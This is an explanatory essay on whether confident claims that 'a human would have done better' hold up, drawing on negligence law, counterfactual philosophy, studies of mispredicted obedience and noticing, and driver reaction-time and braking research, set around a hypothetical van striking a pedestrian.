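# How accurate are confident claims about what a human would have done?

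## What does it mean to say that a human would have done better?

After a road crash, a hospital mistake or an AI system's failure, people often say that a competent human would have avoided it. This is a counterfactual performance claim, a statement about how a person would have performed in a situation that someone or something else faced. The comparator is the imagined person, though it can also be a group of people or a computer model of a person. Judges rule on such claims in negligence cases, and hospital managers rely on them when deciding whether to blame a nurse. Companies that build driverless cars also have to deal with them. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the American driverless-taxi company Waymo observed that many people want automated vehicles to be "at least as safe as a human driver", and that it is very difficult to settle what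 this means or how to measure it.

Suppose a van is travelling at 30 mph along a street of parked cars at dusk. A pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead and the van hits her. A bystander says, "Any driver would have stopped in time." It doesn't matter yet whether a person or a computer was driving the van, because the bystander is talking about a hypothetical driver.

### The missing parts of the claim

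Philosophers have long known that sentences of this form depend on unstated facts. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true, but only given oxygen, a dry match, little wind, and more conditions than anyone could list. Which facts are assumed depends on context. If Caesar had been in charge in the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb (if the conversation is about his brutality) or catapults (if it is about his weapons). Added detail can also change the answer. An Olympic athlete would have won the race, but not with a broken leg, unless the other racers were snails.

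The bystander's sentence has the same gaps. First, he doesn't say whether he means an average driver, an attentive one, or an expert. The choice matters in British law. Under the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, a person drives dangerously if the driving falls "far below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver" and the danger would be obvious to such a driver. Police drivers with prescribed training are instead compared with a competent and careful constable who has the same training. Waymo, which had to make a similar choice, thought that passing an ordinary driving test would be too low a standard for its software, and pointed out that driving ability varies widely within the United States alone.

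The bystander probably also pictures a driver who is rested, sober and looking at the right gap between the parked cars. Real drivers are sometimes checking their mirrors or thinking about something else.

The Act also requires courts to consider the circumstances a driver could be expected to be aware of, and any others the accused is shown to have known about. A driver who had noticed the pedestrian swaying at the kerb is therefore more at fault than one who had no chance to see her.

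People most easily overlook the moment at which the imagined human takes over. For a rough calculation, suppose the van's brakes reduce its speed by 7 metres per second every second. From 30 mph, it needs about 13 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers before the driver starts to brake. A driver who takes one second to respond stops with about 4 metres to spare, while one who takes two seconds hits the pedestrian at roughly 26 mph. But if the slower driver had entered the street at 20 mph, the van would have needed only about 24 metres in all, and nobody would have been hurt. So the claim that a person "would have stopped in time" can be true if they take over at the corner, even if it is false when they take over as the pedestrian appears.

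Courts argue about what a reasonable driver would have done. Solicitors Journal's *RTA* describes a case in which a BMW approached a high street at 40 to 50 mph and a man stepped out without looking. The BMW was doing more than 30 mph when it hit him. The trial judge found that a reasonably careful driver would have been doing 10 mph at most, because a pedestrian could step out at any time. In *Zanatta v Metroline* (on The National Archives' case-law site), a bus had hit a pedestrian, and the defence denied that anything should have made a reasonable bus driver slow down sooner. The judge dismissed the claim.

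Finally, the claim depends on how likely the human was to succeed. "Any driver would have stopped" suggests that 100 drivers out of 100 would have. If only 70 would have, the bystander who says this is wrong, though "an attentive driver would probably have stopped" is right. Some philosophers hold that "she might not have stopped" contradicts "she would have stopped", so that even a small chance of failure makes the confident claim false, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is disputed. It seems more useful to estimate the probability. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) presents a way to calculate the probability that a skilled and attentive driver cannot avoid a collision.

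With the missing details added, the bystander's remark might read: "Of 100 attentive drivers with ordinary experience, driving at 30 mph and knowing only what they could see from the seat, about 70 would have stopped after the pedestrian stepped out." This wording is clumsy, but someone could test whether it is true.

### Would, could and should

The longer version is still only about what people *would* have done, which depends on how they behave. People often confuse this with what a human *could* have done, which depends on human and physical limits, and with what a human *should* have done, which depends on a standard someone has set.

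An old analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Hume and Moore, holds that a person is able to do whatever they would succeed at if they tried. The analysis has many critics, but it is adequate here. A driver who responds within a second could have stopped the van in this sense, but that doesn't show how many drivers respond that quickly on a dim street with no warning.

When an expert has shown that a driver who reacted more quickly would have avoided the pedestrian, a court may be tempted to conclude that the actual driver should have done so. A High Court judge warned against this in 2009, in a case held by The National Archives about a driver named Glaze. He said the court must not unwittingly replace the reasonable driver with the ideal one, and must beware of hindsight, particularly in a case with accident reconstruction experts. In the BMW case, the finding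 about 10 mph was also about what a driver should do, and it did not depend on how many drivers actually go that slowly down such a street.

Hospitals often do the reverse and judge what someone should have done by what their peers would have done. HSE's *just culture guide*, from Ireland's public health service, includes a "substitution test", in which managers consider whether similarly qualified and experienced colleagues would have done what the person did. Johnston, an Aer Lingus training captain, proposed the idea in 1995. In his wording, which the online guide *Consequences 6* reproduces, the judges are to imagine someone from the same work area in the person's place and consider events as the people involved perceived them. This is a fair protection against singling out one unlucky person, but a whole ward can share a bad habit, and then the test would excuse something that nobody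 should have done. The judges also have to guess how their colleagues would have behaved, and the result is only as good as that guess.

Sometimes the comparator is not meant to be realistic. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2013), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, give the example of lawsuits in which governments tried to recover the health costs of smoking. Smokers tend to die early, so a tobacco company could argue that smoking saves public money. Courts have usually refused to consider this argument. As a matter of policy, they compare the real world with one in which everyone lives just as long but is healthier.

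### Why a single event is hard to check

The same three statisticians explain why even perfect data may not settle what would have happened on one occasion. In their example, Ann had a headache, took aspirin, and felt better within 30 minutes. To know whether the aspirin caused her recovery, we would have to observe her on the same afternoon without it, which is impossible.

Suppose a large, flawless trial finds that 30% of people recover in that time with aspirin and 12% without. If Ann is comparable with the people in the trial, the probability that the aspirin made the difference could be anywhere from 60% (1 − 12/30) to 100%.

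The same reasoning applies to the van. Suppose an automated van hits the pedestrian in 30 out of 100 variations of the scene, and attentive human drivers would hit her in 12. If all 12 human failures are among the van's 30, humans would have avoided 18 of the van's collisions, or 60%. If none of them are, humans would have avoided all 30. The trial can't show how much the failures overlap, because each real occasion has only one driver. More trials of the same kind would give better estimates of the 30 and the 12, but would not narrow the range of 18 to 30 avoided collisions.

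In general, the probability that a human would have avoided the crash is at least 1 − 1/*r*, where *r* is the risk with the van divided by the risk with a human. If *r* is above 2, a human would more likely than not have avoided the crash, which is the usual test in a civil court. If *r* is below 2, the figures don't settle whether a human would probably have avoided it. Dawid and colleagues add that even this lower limit rests on assumptions that hold only in special circumstances, chiefly that the individual is comparable with the people studied.

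A simulator can show what would have happened if a car had acted differently. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) presents 186 test cases built in the driving simulator CARLA, in which each simulated world was run again with the car doing something different while everything else replayed identically. Real events can't be rerun this way, and a real pedestrian who saw the car brake might have jumped back.

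### Four kinds of evidence

**Physical calculation** works best for showing what no driver could have done. If the pedestrian had stepped out 10 metres ahead, no driver at 30 mph could have stopped in time, since braking alone takes 13 metres. Where stopping was possible, the calculation needs an assumption about the human, and that assumption can decide the result. *A Quantitative Method* reports that its estimate of which collisions a skilled driver could prevent "strongly depends" on the chosen model of the driver. Waymo simulates what would have happened if its test drivers had not taken over from the software, but *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) says that such simulations predict what could have occurred and cannot establish definitively what would have. Calculation also needs evidence of what happened. In one bus case on record at The National Archives, there were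 no skid marks, the vehicle's data recorder was apparently not working and the video was lost. The trial judge in *Zanatta* had more evidence, but according to Keoghs' *Zanatta v Metroline Travel Limited*, a law firm's summary, he too found reconstruction of limited use. The Court of Appeal upheld his decision in 2023.

A more direct check is to put other people in the same situation, in a simulator or on a test track, and count how many cope. This measures what people would do, and replaces the bystander's certainty with a proportion. When the people do the same task as an AI system, their measured performance is called a human baseline. But volunteers know they are in an experiment, so they may be more alert than someone driving home, and nobody's life is at stake when they press a pedal in a laboratory.

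Researchers can also test the people who make these claims by asking them to predict how another group will behave, then measuring what that group does. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), DellaVigna and Pope had academic experts and others forecast how people would perform a task under 15 schemes of pay and encouragement. The experts' average forecast came close to the results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. Studies like this show how far to trust a type of judgement, but they cannot show whether the bystander was right about the van.

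Rates over many similar events, such as collisions per million miles, are the best evidence of who is safer overall but the weakest evidence about any one crash. *A Quantitative Method* points out that a vehicle can have a lower collision rate than skilled humans across a category of situations and still fail in particular ones that a skilled human would have handled. So a company may be right that its cars crash less than people do, and a bystander may also be right that a person would have avoided a particular crash.

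### Ways of being wrong

Suppose the bystander thinks that 95 drivers in 100 would stop for a pedestrian at 30 metres and 80 at 25 metres, when the true figures are 60 and 30. He overestimates the drivers in both cases but knows which case is harder. Anyone who learns the size of this error of level can correct for it. If he thinks the 25-metre case is easier, he has made an error of ranking, and lowering all his estimates together won't correct it. People who are good at estimating levels are not necessarily good at ranking. DellaVigna and Pope found that experts as a group forecast better than non-experts, except at ranking the 15 schemes.

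The confidence of a claim has to be checked separately from the claim itself. *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, a report on research for the US Navy, begins with a typical question: which is longer, the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal, and how likely is it that your answer is correct? Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) define people as well calibrated if, over the long run, the proportion of their answers that are correct equals the probability they assigned. For example, 90% of the things they are 90% sure about should turn out true. Calibration can only be judged over many answers, so a single remark at a roadside can't be called well or badly calibrated. A person can also be well calibrated without any insight into particular scenes. If 60% of drivers stop on average, someone who says "60%" about every scene is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a hard scene from an easy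 one.

Most of these claims are made after the event, so two biases can affect them. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable after learning of it. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the same decision, made with the same information, as better or worse depending on how it turned out.

The last condition guards against outcome bias. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) accept that a bad result can be fair evidence about a decision when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, since it may mean there were warning signs. It is no longer evidence when the judge already has all the same facts. Knowing the outcome can also affect judgments about what other people would have done. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) described a heart operation with an 8% risk of death to 692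 people and asked whether most people would choose to go ahead. Those who read that the operation had failed were slightly less inclined to think so (3.78 against 4.04 on a five-point scale, in an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance), although they were given the same odds.

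## Can people predict how they or others would act in a situation they have not faced?

Hindsight bias can't explain the mistakes people make in experiments that compare one group's predictions with another group's behaviour, because the people predicting don't know how things turned out. This is an advantage over arguments about a real accident, where the outcome is known.

Most of these experiments are about standing up to another person, which is fairly different from braking for a pedestrian. A few are about noticing things, which is more similar to the bystander's claim about the van.

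### Refusing and objecting

In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) ordered 40 men from the New Haven area to give a stranger an electric shock for every wrong answer in a memory test, and to raise the voltage by 15 each time. The stranger was an accomplice and the shocks were fake. At 300 volts, the accomplice pounded on the wall and stopped answering. If a man wanted to stop, the experimenter gave him up to four scripted replies, the last of which was "You have no other choice, you must go on."

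Milgram had also given 14 Yale psychology students a detailed description of the experiment and asked how 100 Americans of varied ages and jobs would behave. The students predicted that between zero and three of the 100 would continue to the maximum of 450 volts, with an average prediction of 1.2. Of the 40 men in the experiment, 26 (65%) did, and none stopped before 300 volts. Milgram got very similar results when he ran the experiment with 43 Yale undergraduates, so the psychology students would have been about as wrong about people much like themselves.

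Psychiatrists' predictions were no more accurate. *The Perils of Obedience* reports that they expected 4% of subjects to reach 300 volts and about one in a thousand to reach the maximum. The experiment they considered differed slightly from the one in Milgram's 1963 paper. Their victim demanded to be freed at 150 volts, while the victim in the 1963 paper made no protest before 300. *The Perils of Obedience* reports that 25 out of 40 subjects obeyed to the end.

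These were all predictions about strangers. Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001), in *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, asked 197 women to predict their own behaviour in a job interview where a man asked whether they had a boyfriend, whether people found them desirable, and whether it was important for women to wear bras to work. The researchers told them to write how they would react, not how they should. Of the women, 68% said they would refuse to answer at least one question, and 16% said they would walk out.

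The researchers then advertised a research assistant job, and male interviewers asked the same questions of 25 applicants who didn't know they were in a study. All 25 answered every question. About a third politely asked why the interviewer wanted to know, but most of those waited until the end of the interview.

In a sample of only 25, a true refusal rate of 10% could still produce no refusals, but a rate of 68% almost certainly would not. The comparison is less direct because only the applicants wanted the job, though wanting it was part of what the first group had to imagine.

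*People overestimate their reactions to racism* (Yong, 2009) describes an experiment by Kerry Kawakami and colleagues with 120 non-black volunteers. Half of them sat in a room with a black actor and a white actor. The black actor bumped the white actor's knee on the way out, and the white actor then said nothing, made a racist remark or used a racist slur. Those volunteers then chose one of the two actors as a partner for a word task. Among the volunteers who only heard about the incident, 10 to 20% expected to choose the white actor, but 63% of those who sat through it did so.

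Yale Alumni Magazine's *Why racial prejudice persists* gives slightly different figures, for 196 participants, but they show the same mismatch between prediction and behavior. Of those who read about the incident, 75% expected to choose the black man as a partner, while 71% of those who saw it chose the white man. Nobody asked these volunteers to confront the person who made the remark. Jennifer Crosby and Johannes Wilson tested confrontation in a 72-person experiment with a homophobic insult. Half of those asked for a prediction said they would confront the speaker, but nobody did. In *Confronting intergroup bias*, a review of research on racism and sexism, Kawakami, Karmali and Vaccarino (2019) concluded that people often overestimate how much acts of prejudice will affect them.

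People also find it hard to refuse a polite request. Sommers and Bohns (2024), in *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance*, found that 27% of people said they would let someone search their phone, while 92% of those who were actually asked agreed. The gap remained when the request was to search a bag, when the sample was more representative of the population, and when the researchers paid people for accurate predictions.

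In the pair's first version of this experiment, an experimenter asked 103 students to unlock their phones and hand them over, so the experimenter could take them out of the room and check for some things. All but three did. In a second group of 100 students, 28% said they would hand over their phones, and 14% said a reasonable person would. A judge who shared the second group's idea of a reasonable person would conclude that nearly everyone in the first group had acted unreasonably.

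The same researchers compared guesses with police records from Los Angeles, where 16,225 of 16,228 drivers agreed to a search in one six-month period. They offered 99 people online a bonus for guessing the number to within three. The average guess was 65% and the median was 80%, both too low but much closer than the students' guesses. The true figure may be a little lower than the records show, since the police may not have noted every refusal.

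Compliance varies between experiments, and sometimes most people refuse. In *Defying unjust authority*, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010) ordered volunteers to make increasingly hostile comments to someone who kept failing at a task. Only 30% followed the orders, and the rest refused at some point. In a later experiment, they and a colleague made an unethical request to 149 people as part of a supposed study of sensory deprivation, and gave them a way to report it. Of these, 77% complied, 14% refused and 9% reported it. Of 138 other people who were only asked to predict what they would do, 4% thought they would comply.

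Someone who had learned from Milgram to expect obedience would have predicted the second of these experiments correctly, but not the first. Obedience also varied greatly across the 23 versions of Milgram's own experiment. So adding 60 points to every estimate of obedience would not be a good correction.

### Noticing

A bystander who says that any driver would have stopped assumes that the driver would have noticed the pedestrian. People often miss large changes in a scene if something briefly interrupts their view, which psychologists call change blindness. *Change blindness* (Simons and Ambinder, 2005) mentions experiments in which half of the observers did not notice that two people in a photograph had exchanged heads, or that the person they were talking to had been replaced by someone else.

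Most people don't expect to miss changes in what they are viewing. *Change blindness blindness* (Beck, Levin and Angelone, 2007) reports that in a 2000 study by Levin and other colleagues, people predicted an 83% success rate in detecting changes that only 11% of viewers had noticed in earlier experiments.

Beck and colleagues then measured both predictions and performance. They asked 102 students to search a picture of a room or a table for a pair of glasses. When a student finished, the screen went blank for a fifth of a second and the picture came back with one object replaced by another. Only 38% could say what had appeared. Other students saw the same pictures with arrows pointing to the change, and said whether they would have noticed it without the arrows and without expecting a change. Of these students, 83% predicted they would notice the change in most of the pictures.

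Another group knew that something would change and looked for it. They found 78% of the changes, close to the 71% that students predicted for this task. The students were therefore far too optimistic only about what people notice while busy with another task.

The researchers tried to improve the students' predictions. Telling some students to imagine searching for glasses when the change happened made almost no difference (66% against 68%). Asking students to predict their performance on both tasks, one after the other, worked slightly better. These students expected to do about 11 points better when looking for a change, but the measured difference had been 53 points.

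A driver checking a mirror is in much the same position as the student looking for glasses. The bystander already knows a pedestrian is about to step out, and he may well imagine a driver who is watching for one.

### Why the predictions go wrong

One explanation is that people imagine the situation without the fear or awkwardness they would feel in it. In the study by Woodzicka and LaFrance, 27% of the women who imagined the interview expected to feel angry and 2% expected to feel afraid. Among the real applicants, 16% reported anger and 40% reported some fear. The more afraid an applicant was, the less likely she was to challenge the interviewer (a correlation of −0.40), while her anger made no measurable difference.

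The phone experiments support the same conclusion. Students who received the request felt less free to refuse than the others had imagined, averaging 3.3 against 4.1 on a seven-point scale. In a follow-up study, the two groups had similar beliefs about whether they could refuse without a penalty, so the people predicting had misjudged how the request would feel.

Leaf Van Boven and colleagues tested this explanation by changing people's moods. People tend to overestimate how willing they will be to dance on a stage in front of others. Those who had just watched a film clip that frightened or angered them made more accurate predictions.

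Giving people a better view of the situation seems to help less. Kawakami's team showed some volunteers a video of the knee incident from the participant's point of view. Yong reports that only 17% of them expected to choose the white actor, while 73% of people in the room did. People who watched Milgram's experiment through a one-way mirror also underestimated how far the men would go, even though they knew all the details. Milgram thought his students might have gone wrong because a written description couldn't convey those details.

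Fear doesn't explain the mistakes about noticing, since a photograph of a living room isn't frightening. People may make those mistakes because the question draws their attention to one feature of the scene and they forget what else would be on their minds. The arrows in the pictures would make this worse, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the students who made predictions about the deliberate search also saw the arrows and predicted well. The other students didn't account for the distraction. *Exploiting failures in metacognition through magic* notes that people know divided attention makes them notice less, so they seem to have the right knowledge but fail to use it.

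People may also flatter themselves when they predict their own behavior. In 2000, Nicholas Epley and David Dunning studied this in work on feeling "holier than thou", which separated people's predictions about themselves from their predictions about others. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports the general finding that people predict their peers' behavior better than their own. If so, it is better to ask a witness what other drivers would do than what the witness would have done.

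But flattery can't explain everything. Milgram's students were predicting the behaviour of strangers and still missed by more than 60 points. In the first phone experiment, people were twice as likely to say that they would comply as to say that a reasonable person would, which is an unflattering prediction about themselves. The follow-up did not find that difference. The word "reasonable" may also have led some students to answer what a person *should* do.

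The racism experiment has a similar problem. According to Yale Daily News, the psychologists Eliot Smith and Diane Mackie suggested that people who read about or watched the incident were thinking of themselves as egalitarians. If so, the participants' answers might be sincere statements of their values, and poor forecasts for that reason.

### When people predict well

DellaVigna and Pope's experts did well at predicting how hard people would work at a task that didn't require anyone to defy an experimenter. They were also predicting group averages, and pooling their answers cancelled out many individual errors. A single witness who says what one driver would have done is predicting one person's behavior, with no other forecasts to offset the witness's errors.

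People can know which situation is harder even when they badly misjudge how well they would do in it. The students in the study by Beck and colleagues correctly expected to miss more changes in more crowded pictures. Among those searching for glasses, 65% noticed the change in a picture with four objects, 41% with seven and 9% with ten. The predictions also fell, but only by about five percentage points for each extra object, roughly half the measured drop.

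People also have some sense of how they will feel. *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* reports on people who forecast their reactions to unpleasant events in their own lives. On days when they expected to feel worse than usual about an event, they generally did, with about half a point more negative feeling for each extra point they forecast. These were everyday events, and they had presumably been through many like them, whereas few of Milgram's students would have had comparable experience.

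People don't always rank situations correctly either. Beck's students initially gave almost the same predictions for the deliberate search and the unexpected change, although the second was much harder. In the follow-up phone study, the experimenter told some students that they had the right to refuse and would lose nothing by it. Actual compliance was a little lower with this notice than without it (83% against 90%), while predicted compliance was higher (30% against 12%). Neither difference was statistically firm, so these results aren't enough to conclude that people get the direction of the notice's effect wrong, but there is also no sign that they can predict it.

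### Does confidence help?

These experiments provide little direct evidence on whether people who are surer of their predictions are more often right, because the researchers mostly asked for a yes, a no or a percentage, not a degree of certainty. The indirect evidence isn't encouraging. Milgram's 14 students were all wrong by more than 60 percentage points, even though they agreed with each other almost perfectly. Such close agreement among 14 witnesses would probably impress a court.

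People may remain overconfident even with experience and regular feedback. In *Unskilled and optimistic*, competitive bridge players predicted their results before each session and learned their actual results afterwards. They knew how good they were compared with other players and remembered their past results without bias, but their predictions were still too optimistic. Weaker players overestimated themselves most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect.

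People aren't overconfident about everything. Older studies of perceptual judgements, such as those by Dawes, Keren and Juslin, mostly found that people were less confident than their accuracy justified, though later studies found overconfidence in these judgements too. The same confident tone might therefore indicate different levels of accuracy in different tasks.

### From social pressure to skill

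The huge errors in predictions about obedience and harassment come from situations in which people know how to do the right thing but find it hard to do. There is no good reason to expect errors of the same size in predictions about braking for a pedestrian. The driver wants to stop, nobody is telling her to keep going, and stopping won't embarrass her, so the question is whether she can do it in time.

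The experiments on noticing carry over better, with some reservations. A sudden movement normally attracts attention, and change blindness is most common when something hides the movement, such as a blank screen or a glance away. Beck and colleagues give the example of a driver who looks down to adjust the radio just as the brake lights of the car in front come on. A pedestrian who steps out in full view of a driver watching the road should be easier to notice than a clock that turns into a picture while the screen is blank.

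People can also underrate their own skills. Moore and Small (2007) found that people believe they are above average at easy tasks and below average at difficult ones. A bystander who thinks of an emergency stop as ordinary driving may overrate himself, while one who thinks of it as a rare and difficult manoeuvre may underrate himself. The finding concerns comparisons with others, so someone could misjudge his rank among drivers and still have a fair idea of how quickly he can stop. They also found that accurate information about one's own performance made the mistaken comparisons worse, while accurate information about other people's performance reduced them. This suggests that a bystander would learn more from seeing how other drivers did in the same situation than from thinking harder about his own driving.

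## How well do people judge a driver's reactions and stopping ability?

The bystander's claim about the van depends on how soon the driver starts to brake and how far the van travels after that, neither of which he can see from the pavement. With the same brakes as before, a van doing 30 mph stops for a pedestrian 30 metres ahead only if the driver starts braking within about 1.3 seconds. In some experiments many drivers react that quickly, but in others few do. Members of the public sometimes overestimate and sometimes underestimate how well a driver can stop.

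### Starting the clock

Engineers call the delay before a driver acts perception-response time. The National Academies' *Perception-Response Time as a Contributing Factor to Crashes* (2024), a chapter in an American road-safety guide, divides it into four stages, in which the driver detects something, identifies it, decides how to respond, and starts to respond, for example by moving a foot to the brake. Most measured times fall between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds, and American road designers allow for 2.5.

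In *Driver Reaction Time*, Green allows 0.3 seconds in an emergency for the brakes to engage and start slowing the car after the driver's foot touches the pedal. In his example, a car at 55 mph needs about 85 metres to stop and covers 37 of them during a reaction time of 1.5 seconds.

The hardest part of measuring a driver's perception-response time is deciding when it begins. The National Academies' chapter usually starts it when the object enters the driver's field of view, but other researchers start it when the driver notices the object. Suppose a pedestrian's head is visible above a parked car for one second before she steps out. The driver notices her only as she steps out, and he brakes one second later. His perception-response time is two seconds by the first definition and one second by the other. An expert who times him from when she became visible, but compares him with drivers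 timed from when they noticed the hazard, will make a normal response look slow.

Measuring reaction time from the moment the driver notices the hazard seems fairer to the driver, but nobody else can observe that moment. Asking drivers to call out when they see the hazard means they will be looking for it. D'Addario (2014), in *Perception-Response Time to Emergency Roadway Hazards and the Effect of Cognitive Distraction*, used eye movements to separate the stages of the response. An older and much better-known experiment had people drive the same road twice.

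### The foam block

In 1986, Olson and Sivak measured how quickly 64 drivers responded to an unexpected obstacle. Green writes in *Let's Get Real About Perception-Response Time* that crash investigators still quote the results, often without having read the original paper.

Forty-nine of the drivers were aged 18 to 40 and 15 were aged 50 to 84. They drove along a quiet country road in daylight at about 30 mph, with an experimenter in the back seat. After 10 or 15 minutes they came over a hill and found a block of foam in their lane, about 46 metres ahead. Instruments recorded where they released the accelerator and pressed the brake. The drivers then drove the route again and pointed out where they had first seen the block. The researchers calculated reaction time by dividing the distance between that place and the response by the car's speed.

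The median driver took about 1.1 seconds to press the brake, and 95% took about 1.6 seconds or less. The older group was no slower. *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* reports an average of about 1.1 seconds for unexpected objects across later braking studies, so the figure seems reliable for this kind of event.

Green objects to using the result for other kinds of hazards. These drivers were fresh and knew that someone was watching them. The block appeared straight ahead, probably where they were already looking, on a road with nothing else to distract them. At 30 mph, they had little reason to fear that braking hard would make them lose control. Green thinks drivers take longer to react to a hazard from the side, about 1.5 seconds on average, because they first have to move their eyes towards it. He also cites an experiment in which parked vehicles nearly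 doubled drivers' response times to pedestrians who suddenly appeared. The "older" group may have kept up with the younger drivers partly because some of its members were only in their fifties.

Some features of the experiment may have made the times longer. A small block of foam more than three seconds away is not very urgent, and drivers usually respond faster when they have less time. Green also points out that the drivers expected the block on their second run. Someone looking for a block should see it sooner, which would start the clock earlier and could lengthen the measured time.

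These differences are large enough to determine whether the van hits the pedestrian. A driver who presses the brake after 1.1 seconds stops about two metres short of her if the brakes work instantly. If the brakes take another 0.3 seconds to start working, the van hits her at about 11 mph. Real brakes slow the van somewhat during that time, so the result lies in between. With a response time of 1.5 seconds and instant brakes, the van hits her at about 14 mph. If the parked cars doubled the 1.1-second response time, the van would hit her at nearly full speed.

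### Why there is no standard reaction time

Green's *Driver Reaction Time* summarises a review he published in 2000, which gave three estimates of reaction time in daylight and good visibility. A driver who expects to brake takes about 0.7 seconds to react. For something common but unexpected, such as the brake lights of the car in front, a driver takes about 1.25 seconds, and for a real surprise, such as a pedestrian crossing from the side, about 1.5 seconds. Other researchers have cited the review more than 1,300 times, but Green now compares it to a monster he let loose and says that a standard perception-response time "cannot and does not exist".

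Experiments at the British transport laboratory TRL support him. *Driver reaction times to familiar but unexpected events* (Coley, Wesley and colleagues, 2008) compared reactions to several emergencies in the same driving simulator. When a car or pedestrian emerged into the road, drivers braked after 0.85 seconds on average, and 85% braked within 1.02 seconds. They took an average of 1.53 seconds when a motorway gantry collapsed and 3.52 seconds when there was a stationary vehicle in the road ahead.

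The first of these results supports the bystander's claim. It comes from the event most like his, and most drivers who responded that fast would have stopped the van in time or very nearly. But the drivers tested were volunteers in a simulator, so they were probably unusually alert.

Drivers took longest to respond to the stationary vehicle because it was far enough away that they didn't see it as a hazard at first. Green gives the example of a driver who sees a tollbooth a mile ahead. She doesn't brake for a long time, but nobody would say she has slow reactions.

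Studies consistently find that drivers respond sooner when a situation is more urgent, according to *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's computer model, which reproduces this pattern, surprise builds up until the driver changes plan. A driver who expects an approaching car to give way needs evidence that it won't. If that evidence arrives gradually, even a fully attentive driver responds later.

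Drivers also wait to see what other people will do. In *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts*, Muttart, Dinakar and colleagues (2026) combined simulator results with recordings of everyday driving. When an oncoming car crossed the centre line 2.5 seconds before impact, drivers began to brake about 1.5 seconds after it crossed, or 1.0 second before impact. When it crossed 3.5 seconds before impact, they began about 2.2 seconds after it crossed, or 1.3 seconds before impact, so they spent most of the extra second waiting. Waiting can be sensible, since a delayed response was associated with avoiding the crash when the other driver steered back into the correct lane.

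Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Looking for an out*, tested what happens when the other car's path is hard to predict. In a simulator, 64 British drivers each met an oncoming car that drifted towards their lane a little over five seconds before the two would collide. For 21 drivers, the car cut right across the lane and left a gap behind it, and 19 of them escaped. For another 21, it stayed near the middle of the road, and 20 escaped. It headed straight at the remaining 22, and 19 crashed.

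In that last version, drivers could have escaped by steering towards the centre of the road without braking, as three of them did, but this would probably have caused a collision if the other car had returned to its own lane. Someone who watched a replay could truthfully say that the crash was avoidable, and could easily add that a competent driver would have avoided it, but that second claim was false for 19 of the 22 drivers.

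The drivers in this experiment typically took 3.5 to 4 seconds to steer or brake, much longer than Olson and Sivak's 1.1 seconds, but nearly all of them avoided a crash when there was a clear way out. The simulator was fairly basic, and two of the five researchers work for Waymo, which has an interest in how people judge human drivers. The contrast between the three versions is more reliable than the exact times.

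Drivers can react quickly and still crash. Johnson and colleagues describe an experiment by Lechner and Malaterre in which a car pulled out at a junction and stopped in the driver's path, 2.0 to 2.8 seconds ahead. Drivers pressed the brake after about one second, but 80% of them crashed.

A bystander who looks up "human reaction time" may find much shorter figures. MIT News reports that people need 0.39 to 0.6 seconds to detect and react to a hazard after a single glance at the road, which is less than Green allows for a driver who already expects to brake. Triggs and Harris, in *Reaction Time of Drivers to Road Stimuli*, complained that most of the earlier studies they reviewed had used briefed subjects. Such figures may be correct for the laboratory task and still mislead a court about a driver who had no warning.

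### What people expect from the brakes

In *Effects of main actor, outcome and affect on biased braking speed judgments*, Svenson, Eriksson and colleagues (2012) told people what reaction time to assume, so that they only had to judge the braking. In one version, a child runs into the road in front of a car. The driver reacts in one second, brakes as hard as possible on a dry road, and stops just in front of the child. Participants then imagined a faster car whose driver starts to respond at the same place, and estimated how fast it would be going when it reached the child.

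The speed *V* after a distance *D* is

*V* = √(*V*₀² − 2*gμ*(*D* − *V*₀*t*₀))

where *V*₀ is the starting speed, *t*₀ is the reaction time, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *μ* is the friction between tyres and road, here 0.8. The formula applies once braking has begun. Before that, the car simply keeps its starting speed.

Suppose the slower car is travelling at 30 km/h and the faster one at 50 km/h. The slower car covers 8.3 metres during the driver's one-second reaction and 4.4 metres while braking, so it stops after about 12.8 metres. The faster car covers 13.9 metres in that first second and hits the child at 50 km/h, before its driver starts braking.

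Few people arrive at this answer intuitively. For American participants, the researchers converted the speeds to 18 and 31 mph. The faster car would still be going 31 mph, but the average guess was 15.5 mph among 88 people at Berkeley, mostly students, and 18.6 mph in a nationwide online panel. Both groups' average guesses were too low for all eight pairs of speeds in the study, and Swedish students had made the same mistake in earlier research.

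Many participants may have roughly subtracted one speed from the other. The Berkeley group's average guesses were all 1 to 9 mph above the difference between the two speeds. For cars at 25 and 50 mph, the average guess was 26 mph, but the faster car would still be doing 50. Subtraction ignores the extra distance the faster car covers before braking starts. It also assumes that braking removes a fixed amount of speed, when a faster car spends less time on each metre of road and so loses less speed over that metre.

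The panel's average guesses ranked the eight collisions by severity almost correctly, reversing only two that differed by less than 1 mph. This was not very difficult, since the correct order nearly matches the order of the starting speeds. But it is another example of people ranking dangers well while misjudging how large they are.

Two details of the story also changed the panel's answers, although neither affects the physics. Participants who read that the car killed a child gave speeds about 6 mph higher than those who read that it crossed a painted line. Those who imagined a driver in general gave speeds about 2 mph higher than those who imagined themselves at the wheel. The Berkeley group's answers differed in the same directions, but not by enough to rule out chance. So people seem to think they would slow the car a little better than others would, even when told exactly how everyone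 reacts and brakes. Reading about the child's death made participants' guesses more accurate, but this may be luck, because their guesses were too low and the death made them guess higher.

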